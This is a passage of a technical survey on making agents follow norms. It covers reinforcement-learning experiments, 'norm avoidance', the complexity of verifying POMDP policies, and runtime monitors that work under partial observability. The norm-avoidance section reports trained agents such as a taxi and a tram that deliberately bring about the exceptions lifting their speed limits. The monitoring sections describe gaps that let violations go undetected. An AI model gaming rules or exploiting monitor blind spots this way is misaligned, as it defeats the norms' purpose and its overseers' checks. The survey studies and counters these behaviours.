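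Because the judge assesses results, the agent can learn to avoid actions that lead to violations much later. But the judge cannot block a violation, and Alcaraz says that the system offers no formal guarantees. If the facts record breaches, a designer could add a contrary-to-duty obligation as another conditional norm. An unrepaired breach would then count as two violations and a repaired one as one.

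Alcaraz tested the architecture on a 10 × 10 grid. The taxi earned 100 points for taking a passenger to a building and lost a little for each step. It had to stay off the pavement, keep to the speed limit and not stop on the road, subject to the stakeholders' exceptions. Training ran for two million steps and took about ten minutes on an ordinary laptop processor.

- In the basic version, the trained taxi scored 77, when the best possible score without a violation was 79. It lost the two points because it could not see exactly when morning would turn into day, which affected where it could stop.
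- In a version with a bonus for picking up a passenger and no time penalty before the pick-up, it reached the compliant maximum of 140.5.
- In a third version, an operator's order could reimpose the speed limit at random, with probability 10%, even when an exception applied. The taxi learned to obey.
- In the last version, a small piece of pavement offered a shortcut. The strict agent went round it. The agent with a tolerance of one violation drove across and earned more.

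These results show that the method works in a small environment with predefined symbols. Both agents used the same architecture, so the experiments do not show whether arguing stakeholders produce better behaviour than Neufeld's simpler rules.

### Norm avoidance

The taxi achieved the perfect score of 140.5 by exploiting a loophole. The stakeholders' arguments allowed it to speed if it was carrying a passenger in the evening, since it then counted as late. Waiting before the pick-up carried no penalty, so the taxi waited until evening and then drove fast without committing a violation.

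Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance because the taxi itself caused the exception to apply. In another example from the thesis, a tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule. It waits at a stop to collect more passengers, becomes late, and speeds.

The formal definition applies when an exception has lifted a norm and the agent then acts against it. There are two possible excuses:

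- Something outside the agent's control lifted the norm, and no fully compliant path leads to the goal.
- The agent lifted the norm while following a fully compliant path to one of its goals, and no compliant path would have left the norm in force.

As worded, the definition classes the behaviour as avoidance unless both excuses hold. Driving on the pavement because an accident has blocked the only road would then count as avoidance. The thesis's test cases class this as correct, so either excuse must be enough.

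The proposed remedies give the agent more to learn than violations and reward. It also estimates how likely each norm is to be lifted. It counts as responsible for lifting a norm if another available action would have made this less likely. Alcaraz compares three ways of ranking actions:

- **Lex** first minimises violations, then acts against norms that the agent itself lifted, and then maximises reward.
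- **Lex-C** adds two steps before reward. It reaches as many goals as possible, then minimises acts against any norm, whoever lifted it.
- **Lex-O** works like Lex-C, but excuses an agent that lifted a norm on a compliant path to another goal.

Alcaraz tested them, along with an agent that only maximised reward, on six small deterministic cases.

| Case | Behaviour that Alcaraz counts as correct | Methods that produced it |
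|---|---|---|
| An obstacle blocks the road and there is no detour | Drive on the pavement | All four |
| An obstacle blocks the road and there is a detour | Take the detour | Lex-C, Lex-O |
| A household's energy agent could use too little shared energy so that it may buy more | Use the right amount and do not buy | Lex, Lex-C, Lex-O |
| The same agent could use less in order to share with neighbours | Share, then buy | Lex-O |
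| A tram could wait for extra passengers and then speed | Leave on time | Lex, Lex-C, Lex-O |
| A tram is at a very busy stop | Wait, keep to the speed limit and shorten the next stop | Lex, Lex-C, Lex-O |

Lex-O's perfect score depends on the fourth case. Alcaraz accepts that some readers will think the agent should share its energy and then not profit from the exception, in which case Lex-C is the right choice. The cases are also tiny and deterministic, and the correct path may be different when actions have uncertain outcomes. Lex-C and Lex-O also need the designer to mark which states are goals.

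Whether avoidance is legitimate depends partly on who does it. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, some people adopted dogs so that they could go outside. Alcaraz argues that a law against this would be unfair to people who simply wanted a dog, but that artificial agents have no such rights and should behave ideally. This argument overlooks agents that act on someone's behalf. If a household may lawfully arrange its energy use to qualify for a purchase, forbidding its software to do so takes an option away from the household.

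It also matters who controls the exception. To get called into a room, the ward robot could ask a nurse whether she wants her delivery now, or it could set off the call button itself. Both make the exception more likely, so they would count the same under Alcaraz's test of responsibility. But if the robot asks, a nurse still decides whether the interruption is acceptable, which is the purpose of the exception. A designer could list the exceptions an agent may ask for and the people who may grant them, and log who triggered each one. That record would also help with a case Alcaraz leaves open, in which two agents lift each other's norms and neither is responsible for lifting its own.

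## Checking compliance before the agent is deployed

Before a robot goes near a patient, its designer needs to know how often it will break its norm, whether its policy was planned or trained. Verification computes this from a model of the ward. Some versions of the problem can be solved quickly and exactly, but no general method can exist for others.

### The questions and their difficulty

A verification question combines a model, a temporal norm and the probability with which the norm must hold, which may be 1 or a lower threshold p. Its difficulty depends on whether the designer already has a policy and whether the agent can see the state.

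| Question | In an MDP | In a POMDP |
|---|---|---|
| Does this policy, with finite memory, comply? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Does any policy comply? | Polynomial time | Depends on the norm, often undecidable |

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. A question is undecidable if no algorithm can answer it correctly for every model.

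"With probability 1" is slightly weaker than "on every trace". A robot that keeps trying to enter a busy disinfection station, with a 0.1 chance of success each time, eventually gets in with probability 1, although a trace on which it fails forever is possible. An even weaker requirement is that policies can come arbitrarily close to probability 1, even if none reaches it. If the sensor's errors are independent, the ward robot can make its risk of an intrusion arbitrarily small by looking more times before it enters, but it can't eliminate the risk.

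*Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) contrasts MDPs with POMDPs. In an MDP, linear programming can compute in polynomial time the highest probability of reaching a set of states. For a temporal norm, a checker first combines the MDP with an automaton for the formula, as planners do, and then computes the highest probability of reaching a region where the agent can comply forever. Tools for MDPs handle several million states, according to *Point-Based Methods for Model Checking in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Bouton, Tumova and Kochenderfer, 2020). In the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the number of basic statements in the formula, but heuristics usually keep it manageable.

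Checking a given policy in a POMDP is also easy if the policy is a finite-state controller. Such a controller has a fixed set of memory nodes, and the current node and observation determine the next action and node. Because the controller makes all the choices, only chance remains. Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* that a checker can then compute the probability of staying safe in polynomial time. For example, the rule "look twice and enter only if both readings are 'free'" needs just a few nodes. As before, treatment is under way on 20% of visits and the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, so the robot intrudes with probability 0.002 per visit if the errors are independent. The rule therefore meets a per-visit safety bound of 0.995 but not 0.999.

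### Why searching for a policy can be impossible

To find the best policy in a POMDP, a program may have to consider infinitely many beliefs and policies with unlimited memory. Suppose the hospital accepts that a new robot will make mistakes, but requires that intrusions eventually stop and that deliveries never do:

FG¬breach ∧ GF deliver.

FG means "from some point on, always", and GF means "again and again, forever". Suppose also that treatment never starts or stops while the robot is at the door. One rule is for the robot to keep taking readings until one kind leads the other by two, then enter if "free" leads and leave otherwise. Under this rule, the chance of an intrusion is 0.2 / (1 + 9²) ≈ 0.0024 per visit. This chance is low but never falls, so over an endless run the robot intrudes infinitely often with probability 1.

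A better rule requires a lead of n on the nth visit. The chance of an intrusion on that visit is then 0.2 / (1 + 9ⁿ). These chances add up to about 0.023 over infinitely many visits, so with probability 1 the robot intrudes only finitely many times. It still delivers to almost every free room, so it satisfies the norm.

This rule requires the robot to count visits without limit, so no robot with finite memory can comply. From any memory node the robot keeps returning to, some short run of sensor readings must lead it to enter. A faulty sensor can produce that run during treatment, so the chance of an intrusion never drops below some fixed level.

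*Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) proves that the general problem is undecidable, using an example of the same form. The stage in which the agent gathers information is replaced with an arbitrary machine whose state the agent cannot see. A compliant policy then exists only if the agent can bring the probability that the machine is in a particular kind of state arbitrarily close to 1. Earlier work had shown that no algorithm can decide whether this is possible for every machine. A person can solve the ward's case by hand, as above, but no program can solve all such cases.

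The table shows how the difficulty depends on the norm when any policy is allowed. It draws on results from Fijalkow and colleagues and from *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol, 2013). Every general algorithm for an EXPTIME-complete problem needs exponential time on some inputs.

| Norm | Can some policy comply with probability 1? | What is the best probability? |
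|---|---|---|
| Never do B | EXPTIME-complete | Algorithms can approximate it |
| Do A at least once | EXPTIME-complete | No algorithm can approximate it, even to within 1/3 |
| Do A again and again, for ever | EXPTIME-complete | Undecidable |
| Do B only finitely often | Undecidable | Undecidable |

The first two rows differ in whether a program can compute the best achievable probability to a chosen accuracy. For "never", it can compute the best probability of staying safe for 10 steps, then 100, then 1,000, which gives upper bounds that fall towards the true answer. It can also try larger and larger finite-state controllers. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that whenever some policy stays safe with probability above a threshold, a finite-state controller does too, so the best probabilities found this way rise towards the true answer. The program can stop when the two bounds are close enough.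 For "at least once", the probabilities for finite numbers of steps rise towards the answer, but no general method provides upper bounds guaranteed to converge to it.

Even for "never" norms, whether some policy complies with probability above 0.99 is undecidable, because the highest achievable probability may be exactly 0.99, and the bounds would then keep narrowing around it without ever settling the question. A hospital loses little by accepting an answer of "between 0.989 and 0.991".

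### How tracking only the possible states goes wrong

One shortcut is to drop the probabilities and track only the set of states the agent may be in, as Carr and colleagues' shields do. A POMDP with n states has at most 2ⁿ − 1 such sets, so the result is a finite MDP that ordinary tools can solve.

Belly and colleagues show with a two-state example that this can give the wrong answer. Suppose the robot's emergency brake starts out working, fails with probability 1% each day and never recovers. No signal indicates whether it has failed. The norm GF working requires the brake to be working infinitely often. The brake will eventually fail with probability 1, so the probability of compliance is zero.

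After the first day, the set of possible states is always {working, failed}. The checker needs a rule for whether this set counts as "working". If any set that contains a good state counts, the set passes every day and the checker reports that the norm holds with probability 1, even though the chance that the brake still works after a year is about 2.6%.

Counting a set as good only if all its states are good causes the opposite mistake. If the norm were "the brake must eventually fail", which is certain to come true, every day's set would contain "working", so the checker would report that the norm never holds. Equivalent wordings of a norm can also get different results. Belly and colleagues prove that if a set counts as bad whenever it contains a bad state, the method never wrongly approves a norm of the form "B happens only finitely often". In this model, "the brake is in the failed state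 only finitely often" means the same as GF working, but the checker correctly rejects it.

For norms that require something to happen again and again, the robot can safely choose its actions using only the set of states it considers possible, but that set isn't enough to judge compliance. Zhou and colleagues pair each set with the actual hidden state and require compliance starting from every pair. In the pair where the brake has failed but the robot considers both a working and a failed brake possible, the brake never works again, so the checker rejects the norm.

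### Simple norms and finite horizons

The easiest way to avoid undecidable questions is to write the norm as "never" or "at least once" and require that it hold with probability 1. On the ward this is usually too strict, because any sensor reading could be wrong, which rules out certainty.

Over a finite horizon of T steps, the number of possible histories is finite, so a program can in principle check a probability threshold by working through them all. Fijalkow and colleagues note that even deciding whether a policy can earn a given total reward within a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete. If a sensor gives one of two readings each minute, a ten-hour shift has 2⁶⁰⁰ possible sequences of readings, or about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰, so practical tools must still approximate.

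The designer gives up any guarantee about what happens after step T, which matters little if T covers the time until the next inspection. For some norms, a finite horizon is the only sensible choice. Bouton and colleagues tested the norm "never visit C" for a robot on a slippery grid. Over an endless run, the robot eventually slips into C whatever it does, so every policy has zero probability of complying, as with the cleaning robot. The probability would differ between policies if it were measured over a single shift.

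A result for a finite horizon can also give a lower bound for an endless run. If a controller reaches its goal within 100 steps with probability 0.99, it reaches the goal eventually with at least that probability. Chakraborty and colleagues used this to verify a robot that had to move right 50 times along a corridor and then down. Since most cells look alike to the robot, it has to count its steps. Their program found a 53-node controller in 139 seconds, or in 23 seconds with guidance from a different planner.

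### Policies with finite memory

Any robot a hospital buys has finite memory, so a designer may reasonably ignore policies that need infinite memory. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that, under this restriction, deciding whether some policy satisfies a temporal norm with probability 1 is EXPTIME-complete for every norm in the table and for LTL in general, once a program translates the formula into an automaton. A "no" means only that no finite-memory policy works. For example, the hospital's norm that intrusions must stop while deliveries continue would get a "no", although the rule with ever longer looks satisfies it.

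The general bound on memory is still 2^(3·d·|S|) nodes, where |S| is the number of states and d depends on the complexity of the norm. With ten states and d = 2, that is about 10¹⁸ nodes. Questions about probability thresholds also remain undecidable in general, because the designer doesn't know how much memory to allow.

Fixing the number of the controller's memory nodes in advance removes this problem. Heck and colleagues note that finding a deterministic controller of fixed size is NP-complete. They copy the POMDP once for each memory node and look for a memoryless policy in the larger model. If none exists, a controller with one more node might still comply.

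Recent tools find a promising controller by any method, then verify it exactly. Chakraborty and colleagues use a fast planner to suggest actions, then build a small controller that reproduces them. In their example, a robot on a small grid sees only the colour of its cell, and each move succeeds with probability 0.9. The norm requires the robot to avoid bad cells and stay inside the grid with probability above 0.7. The first controller always goes right, and the checker finds that it leaves the grid within four moves with probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. The program uses this counterexample to build a second controller, which goes right three times and then moves up and down between two safe cells. This controller stays safe with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so it satisfies the norm.

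The planner needs no guarantee of its own because the final check provides one. But if the planner's advice is not good enough, the method can fail even when a compliant policy exists.

Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same idea to neural networks. They train a network with memory by reinforcement learning, extract a small controller that imitates it, and verify the controller. On a drone problem with 520,000 states, the network succeeded in 61% of simulated runs. A controller with three memory nodes had a verified success probability of 58%, while an established solver given the same half hour reached 40%. On a smaller problem with 11,000 states, the established solver did better. The drop from 61% to 58% seems a small loss in return for an exact figure, which nobody can compute for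 the network itself.

### Models that reveal their state

In the hospital example, the problem is that the robot can reduce its uncertainty but never remove it. Belly and colleagues instead study models in which the agent sometimes learns its exact state. A POMDP is weakly revealing if, whatever the agent does, it learns its exact state infinitely often with probability 1. It is strongly revealing if every possible transition has some chance of producing a signal that identifies the new state.

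Tracking only the sets of possible states is exact in these models for the following norms, provided that each set takes the highest priority of any state in it. (Priorities are numbers that encode the norm.)

| Type of model | Norms for which the sets give the right answer |
|---|---|
| Weakly revealing | "A again and again", "B only finitely often", or "at least one of the two" |
| Strongly revealing | Every norm in LTL |

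For weakly revealing models, replacing "at least one of the two" with "both" makes the question undecidable again. If a nurse tells the ward robot after each visit whether treatment was under way, the model is weakly revealing, but the information comes too late, and the robot still has to look longer on each visit.

If the nurse instead has a 5% chance of calling out the truth at each step, including while the robot waits at the door, the robot can wait for her to call "free". It then never intrudes, and it waits 20 steps on average. A hospital could therefore make the norm easier to verify by adding an occasional signal that is always right.

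Deciding whether a compliant policy exists is EXPTIME-complete for both rows of the table. *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to probabilities. In strongly revealing models, an exponential-time algorithm can approximate the best probability of satisfying any LTL norm. If policies can satisfy a norm with probability arbitrarily close to 1, some policy satisfies it with probability 1.

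A program can quickly check whether a model is strongly revealing by going through its transitions. Checking whether a model is weakly revealing is EXPTIME-complete. Even in a weakly revealing model, the agent may take a very long time to learn its state. Belly and colleagues construct such a model with n + 2 states in which this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 steps, or over a million steps when there are 22 states.

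The method is useful even for models without revealing signals. A designer can add a small chance of a revealing signal to every transition and solve the resulting easier model. If no policy complies with probability 1 in the easier model, none does in the original. Finding such a policy is inconclusive, because it may depend on signals that the real robot never receives.

Fijalkow and colleagues identify another tractable class of models, in which the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. The agent may start out uncertain, but once it knows the state, it never loses track of it. For these models, an algorithm can approximate the best probability of reaching a goal to any precision. The ward robot's wait at the door belongs to this class if treatment cannot start or stop while it waits. If treatment can start unseen, the robot may lose track of the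 state, and the guarantee no longer applies.

### Approximating with sampled beliefs

Point-based methods compute how good the best policy is at a sample of beliefs and use these values to estimate the rest. Bouton and colleagues use them to check LTL norms in four steps:

1. Combine the POMDP with an automaton for the norm.
2. Find the "success states", from which an agent that could see everything would be certain to comply.
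3. Give a reward of 1 for reaching a success state, so that the expected reward equals the probability of compliance.
4. Run a point-based solver, which keeps a lower and an upper bound on that probability and samples more beliefs until the bounds are close enough.

In one test, a rover had to collect a good rock, avoid bad ones and reach an exit. The model had 12,545 states, and the method placed the best probability of success between 0.979 and 0.980 in 87 seconds. In another, a drone had to cross an area without being directly above a ground agent, which it could see only from nearby. This model had only 2,402 states, but the solver ran for three and a half hours and reached its memory limit with the bounds still about 0.02 apart. The number of states alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The drone model was harder because the drone may be unsure which of many positions the ground agent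 is in, so the solver has far more beliefs to cover.

Bouton and colleagues write that the bounds can be made arbitrarily close with infinite computing time. The impossibility result for "at least once" shows that this can't be guaranteed in general.

A more serious problem is that step 2 assumes the agent can see the state. Zhou and colleagues showed that this shortcut can produce wrong results. In their small example, a method that used it calculated a probability of 1, but its policy never satisfied the norm. Their own method found a policy that complies with probability at least 0.8. The shortcut does no harm when the task ends at the goal, as it does for the rover and the drone, because the agent needs no further policy. It matters for norms that apply indefinitely, including most duties on a ward.

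The newer method has handled combined models of up to 43,200 states, taking about 190 seconds for each of its two stages. But its lower bounds can be very loose, so a bound near zero may mean only that the search failed. On the largest grid, the reported probability of visiting a goal infinitely often while avoiding traps was 0.058. For visiting the goal at least once while avoiding traps, it was 0.000, even though every trace that satisfies the first norm also satisfies the second.

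The table compares some of the problems these tools have solved.

| Source | Problem | States | Probability | Time | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouton and colleagues | Rover and rocks | 12,545 | 0.979 to 0.980 | 87 seconds | Bounds on the best policy |
| Zhou and colleagues | Grid with traps, goal infinitely often | 28,800, with automaton | 0.058 | 250 seconds | Lower bound on the best policy |
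| Chakraborty and colleagues | Guessing which of four cards has a duplicate | 197 | Above 0.5 | 184 seconds | Verified for a controller with 108 nodes |
| Hudák and colleagues | Drone | 520,000 | 0.58 | About 30 minutes | Verified for a controller with three nodes |

No tool is best on every problem. Chakraborty and colleagues tried three on randomly generated grids where a robot had to avoid holes. On grids of 25 cells, a tool that explores beliefs generated about 18 million beliefs and still could not guarantee any positive probability of safety. A tool that starts with small controllers took a few thousandths of a second to find a single-node controller that was safe with probability above 0.5. On problems that need a lot of memory, the same tool often found nothing within ten minutes.

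### Choosing the question

A designer can avoid most of the hard questions by working in this order:

1. If there is already a policy, write it as a finite-state controller and check it. This is cheap and works for probability thresholds.
2. If there is no policy, solve the model as though the robot could see everything. If even that robot cannot comply often enough, no policy can, and the norm or the ward has to change. The clash between the noon delivery and the treatment rule would show up here.
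3. If the norm must hold with probability 1 and has the form "never", "at least once" or "again and again", track the sets of possible states together with the hidden state.
4. For other norms that must hold with probability 1, check whether the model is revealing. If it is not, add revealing signals to look for a "no", and search for a finite-memory policy to look for a "yes".
5. If a probability threshold is enough, set a horizon based on the robot's working life. Find a good policy by any method, extract a controller and return to step 1.

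If the search finds no compliant policy, the designer should record the answer as "unknown", because only a proof or an upper bound can show that none exists.

### What a proof does not cover

A verified probability holds for the model, which may not match the ward. The rule of looking twice met the 0.995 bound because the model treated the sensor's errors as independent. If the second reading copies the first a quarter of the time, the chance of an intrusion rises from 0.002 to 0.0065, and the rule no longer meets the bound.

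Results about probability 1 are less fragile. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that small errors in the transition probabilities do not affect these results, which depend only on which events are possible. But even a result with probability 1 may be wrong if the model leaves out a possible event, such as a sensor that sticks on "free".

A designer who does not trust the model's probabilities can replace them with ranges. In *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026) treat the values within these ranges as chosen by an opponent, who may choose again at every step. They prove that solving the resulting problem is equivalent to solving a game with hidden information. For "never" norms that must hold with probability 1, the problem remains EXPTIME-complete even with ranges. For most other norms in POMDPs, questions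 about probability thresholds or about ending a behaviour remain undecidable.

Hudák and colleagues instead check one controller against a finite family of models. One test used 3,200 versions of a drone problem, each with up to 44,000 states. Their controllers typically achieved 0.59 in the worst version, while an older method achieved 0.01. Training on the worst versions found so far worked much better than training on random ones. For the ward, the family could include a sensor that sticks, a busier morning and a nurse who forgets to press the button.

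The formula may also be wrong. Bouton and colleagues' rover satisfies "never pick up a bad rock" with probability 1, because it can comply by picking up nothing. An idle ward robot would also pass a check of the treatment rule. The designer should therefore verify the duty to deliver along with the prohibition, and test the formula on a few traces that the nurses have already judged.

Finally, the terms in the formula may not mean what the hospital thinks. If *treatment* stands for the robot's estimate rather than the hidden fact, a robot that follows the rule of looking twice can comply with probability 1 and still walk in on patients. The designer should define the term by the hidden fact and include the sensor's errors in the model.

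## Detecting violations while the agent runs

Verification covers every run that a model allows, while a monitor checks the actual run, including events the model leaves out. In *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) describes monitoring as particularly useful for systems that an observer cannot look inside or can only partly observe. With only a partial view, however, the monitor sometimes cannot determine whether the agent broke a norm.

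### When a monitor cannot decide

Alechina and colleagues define a monitor by the yes-or-no queries that it can put to a state. Two states look alike if they give the same answers to every query, and two traces look alike if their states match one by one. The monitor then returns one of three verdicts:

- "violation" if every trace that looks like the observed one violates the norm
- "compliance" if every such trace complies
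- "undetermined" if some violate the norm and others comply

A monitor is perfect for a norm if it never returns "undetermined". The same sensors can be perfect for one norm and imperfect for another.

In the paper's speed-limit example, the 60 mph limit applies between positions 1 and 3. At position 2, a car may be travelling at 60, 70 or 80 mph. A camera identifies the car's position and whether it is going faster than 70 mph.

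| Speed at position 2 | Camera's answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Not above 70 | Undetermined |
| 70 | Not above 70 | Undetermined |
| 80 | Above 70 | Violation |

This camera can never show that a driver complied, because a car doing 60 always looks like a car doing 70. Similarly, a ward monitor with no information about treatment can never determine whether an uncalled entry is a violation, though it can confirm compliance when the robot stays in the corridor.

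### Weakening the norm until the monitor can check it

When better sensors are too expensive or impossible to install, Alechina and colleagues replace the norm with a weaker one that the existing monitor can check perfectly. Any trace that violates the weaker norm must also violate the original, so the monitor may miss violations of the original but never reports a false one.

The method replaces each formula in the norm with one of two approximations built from the monitor's queries. The inner approximation is true only when the query answers guarantee that the original formula is true. The outer approximation is true whenever the answers allow the original formula to be true.

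No set of answers guarantees "at position 2 and doing 60", so its inner approximation is "false". Its outer approximation is "at position 2 and not above 70". (The paper prints the "above 70" case here, but its definition gives "not above 70".) For "at position 2 and doing 70 or 80", the inner approximation is "at position 2 and above 70", and the outer one is "at position 2".

The recipe for a conditional norm with a deadline depends on whether it is an obligation or a prohibition.

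| Norm | Condition | Required or forbidden behaviour | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Inner | Outer | Inner |
| Prohibition | Inner | Inner | Outer |

Obligations and prohibitions both take effect only when the condition certainly holds. An agent meets the new obligation if it may have met the old one, and violates it only if the deadline has certainly arrived. It violates the new prohibition only if the forbidden behaviour has certainly occurred, and the prohibition lapses as soon as the deadline may have arrived.

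In the road example, the prohibition becomes "do not exceed 70 at position 2" and the obligation becomes "pass position 2 at no more than 70". Both detect the car going 80 but miss the one going 70.

For the ward, suppose nurses switch on a light outside the room just after they begin treatment and switch it off just before they finish. If the monitor can read the light, the enforceable norm is

(light, prohibition(inside ∧ ¬called), ¬light).

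It misses intrusions in the first moments of a treatment, and it misses all of them if the nurse forgets to turn on the light. In that case, no set of answers guarantees that treatment is under way, so the condition becomes "false" and the norm never takes effect.

Alechina and colleagues prove that their recipe is optimal, meaning that any other conditional norm that uses the same queries and produces no false positives also misses every violation that theirs misses. They require the guarantee to hold however the system moves from state to state, because a norm that relies on accidental features of one model could fail after a small change. The recipe therefore cannot use facts about how states follow one another. For example, if a car reached position 3 too soon to have been driving at 60, the approximated norm would not use that evidence.

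The computation can take a long time. Twenty queries have about a million possible combinations of answers, and under a standard cryptographic assumption, some approximations must be exponentially long. But the designer does this work only once, before the agent starts. The monitor then needs only the usual single flag, though it may have to evaluate long formulas.

Swapping "inner" and "outer" throughout the recipe produces a stricter norm, which catches every violation but also flags some agents that committed none. In the road example, it would flag every car that passes position 2. That would be useless for issuing fines, but a hospital might accept many false alarms if each one only prompted a nurse to look through the door.

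### Combining monitors

Several weak monitors together can sometimes detect a violation that none of them can detect alone. *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout, 2013) represents a monitor as a function that takes the actual run and returns the set of runs it might have been. A program combines monitors by keeping only the runs that appear in every monitor's set.

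Suppose one hospital system records when the robot enters room 12 without a call, and another records when treatment is under way. An intrusion is an uncalled entry during treatment, so detecting one requires both records. Together they are enough to detect every intrusion, provided the systems' clocks agree.

In the paper's main example, two cars approach a narrow stretch of road from opposite ends. The car from the right has priority if both are waiting, and the two must never be on the stretch together. The car from the left can break these rules in three ways:

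- It enters while the other car is waiting and continues to wait.
- It enters at the same moment as the other car.
- It enters while the other car is on the narrow stretch and stays there.

Each of the three monitors, one per case, detects only some violations, but together they detect all of them without false alarms. Bulling and colleagues prove that checking whether a given combination of monitors is sufficient is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as checking an LTL formula on a model. The paper includes no experiments.

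### Reconstructing unseen actions

A monitor can also infer some of what it did not observe. Criado and Such's *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* gives the example of three robots that move between six offices, a to f. No robot may enter an office that another robot occupies. Cameras cover only some of the corridors.

The robots start in offices a, d and e. A camera records the first robot moving from a to b, while the other two move through corridors without cameras. In the next step, a camera records the third robot leaving office a. The third robot must therefore have moved from e to a in the first step, when the first robot still occupied a, so the monitor detects a violation that no camera recorded.

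The second robot could have moved from d only to a or e, and both were occupied. The monitor cannot determine which move the robot made, but either one broke the norm. Criado and Such call this a discovered violation. They point out that when an agent has only forbidden options, the norm may be badly designed. That seems to be the case here, since the example does not let robots stand still. If robots could wait, the monitor could no longer infer that the second robot had violated the norm.

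Full reconstruction searches for every combination of unseen actions that fits the observations and accepts only the actions common to all of these combinations. This takes exponential time. An approximate version considers each agent's possible actions separately and runs in polynomial time.

Criado and Such tested the approximate version in simulations with up to 500 offices and 250 robots, which moved at random for 100 steps. They repeated the simulation 100 times with random corridors and cameras. The table shows the percentage of violations detected.

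| Corridors with cameras | Without reconstruction | With reconstruction | Part of the second figure that was only discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 23% | 9% |
| 40% | 31% | 52% | 12% |
| 60% | 55% | 81% | 10% |
| 80% | 78% | 95% | 4% |

In small versions of this scenario, the approximate method did about as well as the full search. The full search had a clearer advantage in randomly generated scenarios with several norms and with actions that depended on one another. In small scenarios of this kind, with a 40% chance of observing each action, the full search detected 56% of violations, the approximate method 45%, and a monitor without reconstruction 32%.

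The method relies on a correct and complete list of what can change the state. If a porter had carried the third robot into office a, the monitor would have attributed the violation to the robot. The method also assumes that each action has one definite result, but a drone found in the playground may have steered in or slipped in. With the earlier drone probabilities, the entry is seven times as likely if the drone steered in, which is strong evidence of steering but not proof.

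### Choosing whom to watch

If a monitor can follow only a few agents at a time, it helps to choose those with an opportunity to break a norm. In *Selective Norm Monitoring*, Criado and Such (2016) list the actions each agent could take in the next step, then multiply the share that might violate a prohibition or fulfil an obligation by the share that certainly would. The monitor watches the agents with the highest products.

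Their example is a file-sharing system in which nobody may open a file that another user has open. The monitor can watch one of three users:

- The first user has not logged in and can only do that, so the monitor can take the action for granted.
- The second user has file 1 open and can upload it, download it or close it. None of these breaks the norm, so the score is 0.
- The third user can log out, open file 1 or open file 2. Opening file 1 would break the norm, so the score is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.

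The monitor watches the third user, who opens file 1.

Criado and Such compared this ranking with choosing agents at random. One test used randomly generated scenarios with up to 100 agents. Another simulated doctors subject to more than 2,900 US confidentiality laws. The doctors receive requests for patients' data and decide at random whether to check the law before replying. The table shows the percentage of violations detected.

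| Agents watched | Random scenarios: chosen at random | Random scenarios: ranked | Doctors: chosen at random | Doctors: ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13% | 26% | 20% | 33% |
| 40% | 26% | 43% | 40% | 57% |
| 60% | 40% | 61% | 60% | 77% |
| 80% | 52% | 76% | 80% | 95% |

If the monitor no longer has enough information to determine whether a norm applies to an agent, no action is certain to violate that norm. The second fraction is therefore zero, and so is the agent's score in the ranking. The monitor then does not observe the agent, so it does not regain the missing information, and the agent could go unobserved for a long time.

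Ranking also makes the overall violation rate harder to estimate, because the watched agents are not typical. A hospital that wants both to catch violations and to estimate their rate should reserve some checks for agents chosen at random.

### Buying sensors on a budget

Other work is about choosing which sensors to install. *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-agent Systems* (Criado, 2018) describes a smart home where users must not raise or lower the thermostat, or open the window while the air conditioning is on. An air-conditioning controller that reports its settings costs 5 units and a window sensor costs 1, but the budget is 5, which is not enough for both.

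The cheap window sensor detects no violations because it cannot show whether the air conditioning is on. The controller lets the monitor check both thermostat rules. In the paper's example run, a user raises the thermostat and later opens the window, and the controller detects only the first violation.

To choose among many sensors, Criado scores each set by adding up, over all norms, the fraction of the norm's parts (the regulated action, the activating condition and the expiry condition) that the set can observe. The controller scores 1 + 1 + 2/3 = 8/3 and the window sensor scores 1/3. A program builds one selection by repeatedly adding the sensor with the highest score, and another by repeatedly adding the sensor with the highest score per unit of cost. It keeps the better selection.

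This procedure achieves at least about 32% of the best possible score. The guarantee depends on diminishing returns, meaning that a sensor never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set within it. The score measures coverage, not violations detected, so it counts a third of a norm for the window sensor even though that sensor cannot check the norm. If the score counted only fully checkable norms, the guarantee would not hold, because two sensors may add to the score only when used together.

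Criado ran each experiment 1,000 times and compared the method with three alternatives:

- **The best possible selection.** In small random scenarios, the method detected 89% of the violations and fulfilments that an exhaustive search could detect.
- **Buying the cheapest sensors first.** The method detected 7% to 16% more in random scenarios. The difference in coverage was often small. With 40% of the money needed for every sensor, it could fully check 52% of the norms in large scenarios, compared with 50%.
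- **Choosing different sensors at every step.** This detected slightly more in random scenarios but did much worse in standard planning problems, where it could not predict the agents' next actions.

Switching sensors can also make it harder to prove that an agent failed to do something it was obliged to do, because the monitor must rule out that the agent did it at any time while the obligation was in force. Even a short gap in coverage can make this impossible, whereas a single observation can prove that an agent did something forbidden.

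Krzisch, Oren and Meneguzzi, in *Bounded-Monitor Placement in Normative Environments*, also consider how much harm each violation does. They first work out which sets of monitors can check each norm. Their better heuristic then repeatedly picks the norm with the highest ratio of harm to the extra cost of monitoring it. For example, once a hospital has bought a position tracker for the treatment rule, monitoring a speed limit in the corridor may cost nothing extra.

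The experiments tested the heuristics on eight planning domains. An exhaustive search became impractical with a relatively small number of norms, while one heuristic handled almost 300 in under a second. That heuristic also found the best placement in all the small test problems from three domains, though there were few such problems. The experiments assume that a monitor can always observe the state after an action, which makes the problem easier.

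### False accusations and missed violations

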